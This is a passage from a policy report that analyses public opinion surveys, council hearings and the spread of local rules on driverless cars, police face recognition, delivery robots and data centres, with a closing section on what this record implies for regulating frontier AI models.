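The theory rests largely on average ratings of many hazards, so it predicts which technologies people will want regulated better than it predicts which people will want regulation. Dread also partly measures how severe the consequences would be, and people can be expected to want rules for things that could kill them.

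### Driverless cars: riders and everyone else

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Seventy-one per cent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

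Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. Its measure was less strict, counting anyone at least somewhat comfortable with riding alone. Seventy-two per cent of past riders were, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else.

Some of that difference probably existed before the first ride, because people who are nervous about robotaxis are less likely to book one. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65. Neither survey questioned the same people before and after a ride, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from riding.

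Riding seems to make much less difference to what people want from government. Three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many wanted the option of manual control if something went wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that past riders were just as likely as others to want both. These answers give companies little reason to expect demands for local control to fade once residents have tried the service.

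YouGov asked 1,112 people whether they would support "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town", the survey question closest to a council vote. Thirty-one per cent said they would, while 51 per cent said they would not. In the West, where driverless taxis are concentrated, 22 per cent were very worried about driverless cars, half the share in the Northeast.

City polls also suggest more acceptance where self-driving cars are common. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42 per cent considered them a good thing, 18 per cent were negative and 39 per cent had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. In New York City, where riders can't yet hail a self-driving car, 32 per cent of 500 residents polled were interested in riding in one, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026).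 The cities differ in many other ways and the pollsters asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

National opinion on driverless cars has not moved steadily in one direction. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic in March 2025. That share rose to 32 per cent in May 2026, an increase barely larger than sampling error. In an October 2025 Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald, 13 per cent saw driverless vehicles as the safest option, down from 18 per cent in 2018. Over the same period, more people came to expect the cars to become common, so people can expect a technology to spread without trusting it.

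### Police cameras: what the question mentions

Polls on police surveillance seem to contradict one another. The British interior ministry's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) has the strongest design, a random sample of people aged 16 and over. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* covers a separate survey. In the United States, Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) compares polls six years apart. National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* covers licence plate readers, and GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026) comes from an advocacy group that hired a professional pollster.

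| Source | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* | 3,920 in England and Wales, January 2025 | Police use of face recognition overall | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| Biometric Update | Scottish public, 2025 | Live face recognition by police | 49% comfortable, 48% uncomfortable |
| Morning Consult | 2,202 US voters, August 2025 | Face recognition software in general | 48% support, up from 42% in 2019 |
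| National Policing Institute | 1,435 US adults | Police plate readers in their own community | 35% support, 54% oppose |
| GrowSF | 662 San Francisco voters, July 2026 | Police drones and cameras after an emergency call | 72% support |

Some of the variation depends on what the question asks. An emergency call gives police a reason to look at one place at one time, while a plate reader records every driver who passes. GrowSF found less support, 64 per cent, for continuous live monitoring of open-air drug markets, and adding civil liberties protections raised it to 69 per cent.

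Respondents in England and Wales also had opinions about police use of face recognition despite knowing little about it. Only a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about it, and most supporters said they "tend to support" it. Ninety-seven per cent accepted searches of stored images at least sometimes, but that would include anyone who would allow a search only after a murder.

People respond differently when a poll raises the possibility of error. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reported that more than three in five Britons feared live face recognition would wrongly implicate them, and that almost 60 per cent saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. A person could approve of the tool for catching criminals and still worry about being wrongly identified.

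Support for face recognition is strongly linked to trust in the police. In the interior ministry's survey, 81 per cent of people who trusted the police completely supported face recognition, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. In the United States, trust in the police and experience with them differ by race, and so do the risks people expect from face recognition. In 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 28 per cent of Black adults thought widespread police use of the technology would definitely lead to more false arrests, compared with 11 per cent of White adults. Forty-eight per cent of Black adults and 18 per cent of White adults thought police would definitely use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often.

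People who had heard a lot about police face recognition viewed it more negatively than those who had not, according to Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good*. People who know driverless cars best, by contrast, like them more. A rider finds out within minutes whether the car drives well, but people usually never learn that a camera has scanned their face. Most people know about face recognition from news reports, which cover wrongful arrests more than correct matches.

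### Thin evidence on robots, drones and companions

Survey results on sidewalk robots vary mainly with who answers. Starship's own survey found 97 per cent approval on American campuses, according to Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating*. A Chicago ward survey that went heavily against expansion drew about 500 replies, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. The alderman's office circulated it online after a tense public meeting. A Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so about one in a hundred replied. The campus and ward respondents are both worth hearing, but neither group represents a whole city.

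National figures are even weaker evidence. Alice 96.5's *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025), a radio station's account of a poll by an unnamed pollster, reported 40 per cent support for delivery robots and 35 per cent opposition. Only one American in 11 had seen a delivery robot, so most respondents were judging something they had never seen. In 2018 the US Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG) found that many more people liked the concept than disliked it, especially if the robot would help mail carriers. Graduate planning students at San José State University used a better method for *Robots Among Us*, interviewing people on the street and observing the robots. They noted that the robots bring large benefits only in large numbers, so people's reactions to a few robots may not predict their reactions to hundreds.

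Evidence about disabled people's experiences comes mostly from interviews. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reviews research by Bennett and colleagues, who heard about delivery robots blocking kerb cuts. In some incidents, a robot kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street onto the pavement. The danger there is passing traffic, so a survey question about whether robots are likely to hit people would miss it. General polls can't replace these interviews, because a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about 15 wheelchair users.

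Opinion on delivery drones is the hardest to measure. A pollster surveyed 1,031 adults for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) in June of that year, but the centre's accompanying proposals concern fair prices and equal access, not noise. College Station's neighbours are still a better source on noise than a national sample, because most Americans have never heard a delivery drone descend.

Recent surveys on companion AI measure use more than fear. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. About half of adults use chatbots of some kind and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). More adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. None of these figures measures whether people think an affectionate chatbot is dangerous for a child, as New York's law assumes.

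### Who speaks at local meetings

Councils rarely commission polls, so they learn about perceived risk largely from hearings. The most careful test of whether speakers resemble other residents comes from research on housing. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings between 2015 and 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston. These minutes often give speakers' names and addresses, so the researchers could match 2,580 of 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

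For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), Martin and Venugopal transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings on all subjects from 115 California cities and matched over 100,000 participants to voter records.

| | Speakers near Boston | Others near Boston | Speakers in California | Others in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 | 53 | 48 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
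| Homeowners | 78% (one town) | 61% (same town) | 74% | 70% |
| White, non-Hispanic | Not measured | Not measured | 62% | 46% |

The speakers near Boston had also been registered at their addresses for longer and had voted in about twice as many elections. The gaps in age and home ownership are smaller in California, though Martin and Venugopal consider the racial gap there large even by the standards of voting. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke at a council meeting in a given year.

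Making public hearings easier to attend does not seem to make the speakers more representative of residents. When California cities ended live remote comment after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

The Boston speakers' views differed even more from public opinion. Sixty-three per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15 per cent supported it. But in a 2010 Massachusetts vote on repealing a law that helps developers build affordable homes, 56 per cent of voters in the same communities chose to keep it. In Cambridge, 80 per cent of voters supported the law, but only 40 per cent of comments at the city's meetings favoured new housing. Nearly a quarter of opposing comments mentioned traffic, and one man had commissioned his own traffic study. Almost 15 per cent of opposing comments mentioned flooding.

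Older speakers and men were no more likely to object than others. Einstein and colleagues attribute the opposition mainly to incentives. The burdens of a new building fall on a few neighbours, who hear about it and come to the hearing, while its benefits are spread thinly over people who may not live in the town yet.

The referendum is an imperfect measure of opinion because it asked about a law in general, while a planning board considers a particular building. The same person can sincerely support one and oppose the other. Similarly, some people who approve of driverless cars may object to a depot that beeps all night beside their house. A council should therefore hesitate to treat a poll as the true opinion and the hearing as a distortion.

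### Whether hearings on robots follow the same pattern

Some of the Boston findings should apply here too. A delivery robot also burdens particular people, while customers who save a few dollars have little reason to spend an evening at city hall. Houston's one-sided hearing on rented sex dolls fits this pattern.

Vancouver's hearing on its robot pilot was just as one-sided, but in favour of the robots. The customers' side had organised support from Serve and the province's main business lobby. In housing disputes near Boston, by contrast, the developer was often the only one to speak in support.

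Organised groups on nearly every side, including disability advocates, the Teamsters and company lobbyists, take part in decisions on robots and robotaxis. In reporting its poll, the San Francisco Chronicle noted that much of the lobbying for tighter robotaxi rules comes from unions that represent drivers. Political scientists interviewed by Grossmann in *How rich white residents and interest groups rule local politics* said that public employee unions and business groups often get their way in local government.

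Organised turnout affects how much a council can learn from a hearing about residents' views. If forty drivers attend because their union asked them to, their turnout is good evidence that the union can mobilise, but weaker evidence of how many other residents agree. But a disability organisation may speak for thousands of people who can't easily attend and would otherwise be underrepresented. A simple count of speakers misses this difference. Martin and Venugopal recorded whether each person spoke on behalf of a group, so researchers could in principle separate organised testimony from the rest, but neither study did so for robots.

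The age and sex of speakers may matter less than they appear to, because their effects partly offset each other. Older people are more worried about driverless cars, and 73 per cent of those over 65 want them much more regulated, compared with 30 per cent of adults under 30. An older audience would therefore push a council towards strict rules. Women are also more worried than men but speak less often at meetings, which pushes a council towards looser rules. What people stand to lose probably distorts the views a council hears more than age or sex does.

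Council votes, like testimony, need careful interpretation. In California, 87 per cent of council votes were unanimous, and only about 1 per cent failed. By that standard, Jackson's unanimous ban on delivery robots and San Diego's unanimous robotaxi resolution seem less emphatic, while Glendale's 3–2 splits stand out as real disagreement.

### Councils' reasons and the public's

National polls barely cover blocked pavements, so they can't show that councils have exaggerated the hazard. The people most at risk appear in interviews and at hearings, but they are few, so a council that waits for a majority to complain about blocked kerb ramps may never act.

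Councils that switched off plate readers in 2026 seem to be in line with national opinion. In England and Wales, the most common worry about face recognition, selected by 68 per cent of respondents, was that someone might misuse or hack it, so the councils' concern about who else can see the data is widely shared. Bans on face recognition are less in line with public opinion. Morning Consult found that most American voters approve of law enforcement using it, and only 20 per cent of the British respondents selected bias as a concern, although bias was central to San Francisco's ban. That low figure doesn't settle whether the ban was right, because a risk that falls mainly on Black residents will worry fewer people in a mostly White sample, and a council has reason to protect a minority from a tool the majority likes.

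Unions and the public largely agree in their concern about lost jobs. When YouGov listed possible disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 per cent of respondents chose job losses for human drivers, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. But *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that people expect robots to replace other workers, so the concern may be broad but shallow. Only 17 per cent of YouGov's respondents saw fewer accidents, the companies' main argument for driverless taxis, as an advantage, while 45 per cent liked not being expected to tip.

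**Moral offence.** YouGov's list of disadvantages and the British list of concerns about face recognition had no option for people who simply think the technology is wrong. Houston's council acted largely on that feeling. The petition against the shop shows that many people objected strongly, but many others in a city of more than two million may not have cared.

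## How local rules spread to other cities and upward

On 16 July 2019, two months after San Francisco's vote, Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban city agencies from using face recognition. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, had copied San Francisco's wording into Oakland's law, according to The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans*. Such direct evidence of borrowing is rare, and two cities may act within weeks of each other because the same campaigners lobbied both or because their voters are alike.

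### Four ways a rule can spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to tell such explanations apart using antismoking laws in the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000. They followed three kinds of law from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, the same limits in restaurants, and rules that make it harder for young people to get cigarettes.

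A council is learning when it adopts a rule because the rule seems to have worked elsewhere, and imitating when it copies a city it wants to resemble, whether or not the rule worked there. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

Under economic competition, a council considers what it might lose to its neighbours. It may fear that if it bans smoking in restaurants, smokers will drive to the next town for dinner. Under coercion, a higher government can push a city to act or stop it from acting.

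The researchers could not observe the motives of councils in 675 cities, so they chose a measurable sign for each mechanism. The effects in the table are changes in the odds that a city adopts a law in a given year. The odds are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Estimated effect when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already have the law | Odds 49% higher for every extra 10 percentage points |
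| Economic competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, relative to the city's own | Odds 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city has the law | Odds about three times as high |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject | Odds 26% lower |
| Coercion by preemption | A state law that bars local ones | Odds 94% lower |

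The signs of imitation and learning overlap, because a city can also learn from its nearest larger neighbour. When Shipan and Volden tested all the effects together, the imitation effect shrank from a tripling of the odds to an increase of about 58 per cent. The learning effect fell to about 38 per cent, and the preemption effect hardly changed.

They also checked whether the signs changed over time as the theory predicts. A city that only wants to look like its neighbour should copy it quickly or not at all, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful for years. When they used neighbours' choices from two years earlier, the imitation estimate fell by nearly half and the learning and competition estimates by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business and imitated less.

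The learning measure is the weakest of the four because it records how much a council could have learned, not whether it learned anything. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that antismoking laws had a good record in health research and that cities rarely repealed them. Neither defence applies to face recognition bans. Nobody has properly tested how the bans affect crime or wrongful arrests, and New Orleans lifted its ban within two years. If bans spread within a state, councils may have learned only that a ban could pass.

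### The chance of adopting this year

The method behind these estimates is event-history analysis. It asks how likely a city is to adopt a rule this year, given that it has not adopted one yet. If *h* is that chance, the model is:

log [*h* / (1 − *h*)] = *a* + *b* × (the city's own traits) + *c* × (its neighbours' choices)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The baseline, *a*, can change from year to year, so that a national scare or a new scientific finding is not mistaken for copying. The traits in the smoking study included population, income, education and the share of residents working in health care. They matter because two rich university towns might pass the same law independently. The model estimates *c* from what these traits leave unexplained.

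A city leaves the data after it first adopts a rule, because only first adoptions count. The remaining cities, called the risk set, are the right denominator for each year's adoption rate.

Suppose a city has a 1 per cent chance of adopting a rule this year. If its nearest larger neighbour already has the rule, that chance rises to about 1.6 per cent, according to the combined smoking estimate. Over ten years, the city's chance of adopting the rule would be about 15 per cent instead of 10. If the state barred such rules, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent.

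### Counting face recognition bans

Published tallies of American face recognition bans differ. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, listed 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* counted Minneapolis as the 16th city with a ban in February 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reported roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. The magazine *Governing* counted 21 local governments with bans by March 2023.

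The lists of names are easier to reconcile than the totals. EFF's list of 17 omits four places. Vice includes Alameda, California, and Jackson, Mississippi, and the ACLU of Massachusetts includes Easthampton and Worcester among eight Massachusetts municipalities with bans. Adding the four gives 21, the same total as Governing's, though Governing may have counted different places. Eighteen of the 21 had acted by the end of 2020, which agrees with Biometric Update. The lists include only three places for 2021, leaving two of Biometric Update's five unidentified.

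Counts of bans differ partly because sources disagree on what qualifies. EFF includes Pittsburgh, although a city councillor called the rule there "irrelevant" because of its loopholes. It also includes Madison, Wisconsin, where the council voted 17–2 for a ban, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, but left large exceptions for police. A count of cities would leave out King County, Washington. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) found only 13 bans in January 2021, probably because it counted local laws on police surveillance and then checked which contained a ban.

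Biometric Update's count of zero bans for 2023 is wrong unless its definition was unusually strict. In April 2023 the Anchorage Assembly in Alaska voted 10–1 to ban city agencies from using, acquiring or accessing face recognition, as the same outlet had reported in *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. The article with the zero count was written after that vote, since it cites New Orleans figures that run to July 2023. A strict definition could exclude the Anchorage ban because it has exceptions, including one for investigations that involve several agencies. But that definition should also exclude Madison and Pittsburgh, which would lower the total for 2020.

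The table below counts all the named places, including those with loopholes. The rates use Shipan and Volden's 675 cities as the denominator, so they leave out Northampton and Easthampton, which are too small, and King County.

| Year | Places that adopted a ban | Adopters among the 675 | Cities still without a ban at the start of the year | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Brookline, Northampton | 6 | 675 | 0.9% |
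| 2020 | Cambridge, Springfield, Boston, Easthampton, Santa Cruz, Jackson, Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Pittsburgh, Madison, New Orleans | 10 | 669 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | Minneapolis, King County, Worcester | 2 | 659 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | None | 0 | 657 | 0% |
| 2023 | Anchorage | 1 | 657 | 0.2% |

If the two missing adopters of 2021 were both large cities, that year's rate would be 0.6 per cent, still less than half the 2020 rate. The country has more cities of this size now than in 2000, so the true rates are all slightly lower. A city that repeals its rule does not return to the risk set, so New Orleans counts as an adopter throughout. Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can also study how the abandonment of a policy spreads, which would suit this technology better.

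By the end of 2023, 19 of the 675 cities, or just under 3 per cent, had adopted a face recognition ban. By comparison, about half of American cities of this size adopted some kind of smoking rule between 1975 and 2000. Smoking rules followed the usual S-shaped curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, but face recognition bans stopped spreading before they reached the fast stage.

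The 2020 peak coincided with the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis. Munira Mohammed, who worked on the Minneapolis campaign for the ACLU of Minnesota, told Vice that a ban would have been harder to sell to the city's average white resident before that summer. In an event-history model, much of the peak would appear as an effect of the year rather than of neighbours' influence.

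Thirteen of the 21 places that acted by 2021 are in California or Massachusetts. Learning within a state would produce this clustering, but so would similar politics or an active local branch of the ACLU. The evidence for imitation, in which a smaller city follows a larger neighbour, is mixed. Oakland acted after San Francisco, and Shipan and Volden use those two cities to explain how they measured imitation. In Massachusetts, however, Somerville and Brookline acted before their much larger neighbour Boston.

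There seems to be no event-history study of face recognition bans, and there may be none of delivery-robot rules, though that is less certain. A study of the bans would have 19 adoptions to work with, enough to estimate perhaps one or two effects reliably. Shipan and Volden's model included more than a dozen effects.

### Evidence from data centres

The closest statistical evidence concerns data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI depends on. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found that local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions by October 2026, 534 of them that year. Face recognition bans never reached a dozen in a year. Data centre restrictions may have spread faster partly because a data centre needs land and a permit, which councils already control, and its neighbours can hear it.

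Miklian applied the event-history method month by month. In a typical month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. When a neighbouring county with the same opposition group had adopted one in the previous three months, the figure was 5 out of 54.

Miklian estimated the difference at 5.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 12.7) after controlling for the state, the month and whether the county had a project of its own. The interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive, although the paper's abstract describes a strong effect of proximity. For counties that shared a group but no border, the estimate was 1.4 points, with an interval that just included zero.

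A company's arrival had a much clearer effect. In the six months after a developer announced a project, a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction rose by about 1.8 percentage points. The increase in later months was 0.5 points or less. Neighbouring councils may therefore act at about the same time simply because the same company has arrived in each of their areas, as may have happened with delivery robots in Los Angeles County.

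However, 256 of the 445 counties had no recorded project when they acted. Some may have been preparing for one, much as Jackson, Wyoming, seems to have banned delivery robots before any company arrived. Such preparation is the best sign that councils pay attention to events elsewhere, since nothing had yet happened at home. But the inventory may be missing projects, and developers may approach officials long before they announce one.

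An Iowa case shows why it is hard to tell from dates whether one local rule led to another, even with a good record. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new data centre applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause. Waterloo's residents may have heard the broadcast, but they had also learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which would have been reason enough for a pause without Linn County's example.

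### Model texts and campaigns

The spread of face recognition rules is better documented than their dates alone suggest, because campaigners publish what they do. San Francisco adopted an approval procedure that Oakland and Berkeley already had (EFF, 2019), and those two cities then copied San Francisco's ban, so all three ended up with nearly the same law.

The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for state and local resistance to federal power, says that the wording of San Francisco's approval law followed an ACLU model that the center had helped to write. By mid-2019, thirteen local governments had some version of the law.

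In those places a ban needed only a short amendment. San Francisco's ban was five sentences long, and Hofer said the existing law made the ban easy to copy. Rebecca Kaplan, president of Oakland's council, said councillors from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ithaca, New York, had called to ask for the text. Cambridge passed a ban the following January, but Ithaca is not on any of the lists.

Having a ready-made text does not guarantee that a council will pass it. The Daily Beast suggested in 2019 that Nashville, Tallahassee and Yellow Springs, Ohio, could ban face recognition with a small amendment to their existing surveillance laws. None of the three is on the lists of cities with bans. The article also noted that the first three cities to ban the technology all had left-leaning councils.

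The ACLU of Northern California later published *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)*, with blanks for the name of the municipal code and the article number. Its opening clauses include a statement that more than half a dozen cities have already passed bans. EFF offers a model bill alongside its list of places with bans. Such lists are meant to persuade other councils, so their compilers have some reason to be generous about what they count as a ban.

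Fight for the Future ran the most public campaign. In July 2019 it launched an interactive map of where American governments used face recognition and where people were resisting it, and a tool-kit for activists who wanted a local ban, according to MeriTalk's *Fight for the Future Launches Facial Recognition Map*. The map relied on updates from the public (Fight for the Future, 2019). None of Shipan and Volden's signs directly measures the influence of national campaigns like this one. If a national group persuades two neighbouring councils separately, the model will show a neighbour effect, although neither council influenced the other.

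Cities also change the rules they copy. By 2022 Oakland's definition of face recognition covered software that infers emotions or associations from a face or body, which San Francisco's did not. Boston's ban forbids asking another agency to run a search. EFF found that 12 of the 17 laws had no exemption letting police use a match from another organization when investigating a specific crime.

Organisers told Vice that the bans had not spread further because successful campaigns often followed a scandal, such as the discovery that police had denied using the software, and momentum faded quickly without one. If they are right, councils respond to local events and then look for a text, so a model ordinance makes a law quicker to write but is seldom the reason for it.

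The 2026 votes on licence plate readers seem to follow the same pattern. In October Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban them, after a coalition of organisations campaigned for a ban, according to The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026). San Diego, New Bedford and Providence voted against the cameras within the next seven weeks. The four cities are in different states, so a measure based only on neighbours or cities in the same state would miss any connection. Much of the anger in these cities concerned one company, Flock, and national reports of data sharing reached all of them.

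Approval laws are still spreading. In August 2026, Urbana, Illinois, began requiring council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

### From cities to states

A local law can make a state law more or less likely. Legislators may see that a rule works and is popular, and businesses that have to follow it may want their competitors to face it too. But the people who cared most about getting a rule may stop pressing the state once they have a local one. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, call the first outcome a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve effect.

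They tested both on antismoking laws in all 50 states between 1975 and 2000. On average, local laws had no detectable effect on what the state did. But the effect ran in opposite directions depending on how professional the legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how many staff it had and how long it sat.

Their estimates for restaurant smoking laws show how much the effect of local laws varied with legislators' pay. In a state that paid its legislators nothing, the chance of passing a state law in any year was about 4 per cent if no city had acted, and close to zero once local laws covered half the population. With salaries of $35,000, the chance stayed at about 2.5 per cent whatever the cities did. In the best-paid legislatures, it rose from under 2 per cent to more than 16 per cent as local coverage rose from zero to half the population.

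The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states, and the two effects roughly balanced in another third. Local laws raised the chance of a state law where health organisations were among the ten most influential groups in the state capital, and lowered it where those organisations were weak. But when Shipan and Volden examined each kind of law separately, this lobbying result was statistically clear only for sales of loose cigarettes. Well-paid legislatures are also mostly in large states, so the salary figures may partly reflect other features of those states.

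Massachusetts looks like an incomplete case of the snowball effect. Seven municipalities had banned face recognition by the end of 2020. A state commission recommended new limits in March 2022, and in January 2023 lawmakers introduced a bill to enact them, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023). Later in 2023 or afterwards, Biometric Update reported that legislators were still working on a bill to limit police use.

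After San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley restricted face recognition, California imposed a three-year moratorium on some police uses of it, starting in January 2020. When the moratorium ended in January 2023, Phil Ting, the Assembly member who had co-sponsored it, proposed a bill to allow the technology with conditions. The ACLU, which had worked with Ting on the moratorium, backed a rival bill.

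States can pass laws without local ones coming first. Vermont and Virginia were the first two states to ban police use of face recognition without specific permission in law, and neither has a city on the lists. In Virginia, Delegate Lashresce Aird had proposed only requiring local governments to approve the technology before police used it. After journalists revealed that officers were using Clearview AI's software, Aird found enough support in the state Senate for a ban. States also wrote their companion chatbot laws before any city had one.

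Campaigners also ask cities and states for different things. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said the group wanted face recognition bans from cities but a moratorium from the state, because states "have the capacity to regulate" and cities mostly don't, according to Techdirt's *Somerville, Massachusetts Becomes The Second US City To Ban Facial Recognition Tech* (2019). The approval laws suggest that cities can regulate somewhat more than Crockford allowed. Still, a city may choose a total ban because it has limited staff and powers, so the ban's supporters would not necessarily want one statewide.

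Opponents of a technology choose the level of government where they are strongest. Mohammed said that police lobbyists were powerful in state legislatures, which pushed campaigners towards city councils. Similarly, the 2008 smoking study found that cities were more likely to adopt smoking laws in states with more tobacco lobbyists, though Shipan and Volden treat this as only suggestive. Delivery-robot companies have instead taken their draft bills to state legislatures.

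### When the state acts first

The tobacco industry was losing in cities, so it deliberately turned to state legislatures for preemption laws. The 94 per cent fall in the odds of a local law shows how well this worked. In North Carolina, the legislature gave local governments three months to pass smoking rules before its preemption law applied, and let them keep whatever they passed. They adopted 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before. Portland, Oregon, is taking the same approach with its robotaxi rules, but the North Carolina rules survived only because the state law protected them.

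State laws on delivery robots less consistently limit cities' power to regulate. Bauer, Funk and colleagues (2024) reviewed these laws for the National League of Cities, which represents local governments. By September 2023, 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) had a law on the robots. Thirteen of these laws left cities free to regulate the robots, 12 allowed some local regulation, and only West Virginia's barred it completely.

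The middle group varies widely. It includes Wisconsin, where a city may keep robots off particular pavements or bicycle paths but not off all of them. A city in such a state can adjust a decision the legislature has already made. Louisiana, in the freer group, lets a local government ban the robots if it finds that public safety requires it. The other 25 jurisdictions had no law, so their cities could still act first if they had the general authority to do so.

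Seventeen states had laws on how local governments may use face recognition. Six dealt only with police. Others restricted the technology in schools, often by requiring written consent before anyone collected a child's biometric data. Vermont banned police use until a state council recommended a policy. The state's league of cities and towns had a seat on that council, which let local officials influence the state rule without passing ordinances.

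Higher levels of government can also use money to influence lower ones. In 1992 Congress threatened to withhold some health grants from states that did not stop shops selling cigarettes to minors. After that, the odds that a state would restrict sales of loose cigarettes tripled. A proposed federal moratorium on face recognition would have worked partly the same way, by withholding some federal funds from state and local governments.

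### Local experiments in China

Chinese cities have also written early rules on face recognition and robots, but the central government has much more control over which rules last. China's Legislation Law lets large cities pass regulations on certain local subjects, but the province must approve them and they may not contradict national law. American cities in home rule states can usually pass rules without prior approval, though a higher authority may overrule them later.

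Hangzhou, a technology centre near Shanghai, considered regulating face recognition because residents had complained about it. In 2019 a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a safari park there for requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. The next year the city's legislators considered a draft rule to stop property managers from forcing residents to use their faces or fingerprints to enter their housing compounds.

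A national rule soon followed in July 2021, when China's Supreme People's Court said that residents who object to face scanning as the only way into their compound can demand a reasonable alternative. Since June 2025, national regulations from the internet regulator and the police ministry have barred organisations from making face recognition the only way to check identity where another method would achieve the same purpose.

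Hangzhou's draft came before the national rules, which is consistent with local rules spreading upward but is weak evidence that Hangzhou caused the national rules. Guo's case had drawn attention across the country, and Beijing was already drafting a national law on personal data. The Chinese rules also differ from the American bans. Hangzhou's draft and the national rules mainly protect people from property managers and businesses, while San Francisco's ban restrains the police and does not cover businesses.

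Hangzhou's regulation on embodied robots, in force since 1 May 2025, is meant to promote the industry, for instance by supporting research and providing places to test and use the machines. Glendale and Chicago, by contrast, were trying to limit machines already on their pavements. Hangzhou is home to Unitree, one of China's best-known robot makers. In Shipan and Volden's terms, the regulation looks like a case of economic competition encouraging adoption, because a city that welcomes robot companies hopes to take business from others.

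The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has called the wider Chinese practice "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try out a policy with the encouragement or tolerance of the central government, which then decides whether to extend it nationwide, change it or let it lapse. Shenzhen, which has wider powers to legislate as a special economic zone, adopted rules for driverless cars in 2022, before China had a national law on them. San Diego could only pass a resolution asking California for the power to make such rules.

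Central government control makes it harder to tell whether rules spread from one Chinese city to another. If several cities adopt similar robot regulations, they may be learning from Hangzhou, competing with it or responding to the same signal from Beijing. An event-history model could include a term for national policy, as the smoking study did for state laws, but it would still leave out proposals that local officials dropped because they expected the province to refuse them.

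## How far the record applies to advanced AI

No American city appears to have passed a rule on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Anyone who wants to predict how governments will treat them from what cities did about robots and cameras needs an argument with three premises:

1. Local reactions reveal public concerns that last.
2. Local rules spread upward, to states and then to national governments.
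3. The same concerns, and the same ways of acting on them, apply to general-purpose models.

If the third premise is false, the first two hold only for robots, cameras and similar machines.

### Whether the concerns last

Several early rules did not last. Virginia replaced its 2021 restrictions on police face recognition a year later. Governing reported that California's moratorium on using face recognition with police body cameras expired after a bid to renew it failed by two votes. Scott Surovell, the state senator behind Virginia's replacement law, suspected that people had felt the same discomfort when police first used radar to catch speeding drivers. On this view, early ordinances mostly reflect discomfort with unfamiliar machines, which fades over time.

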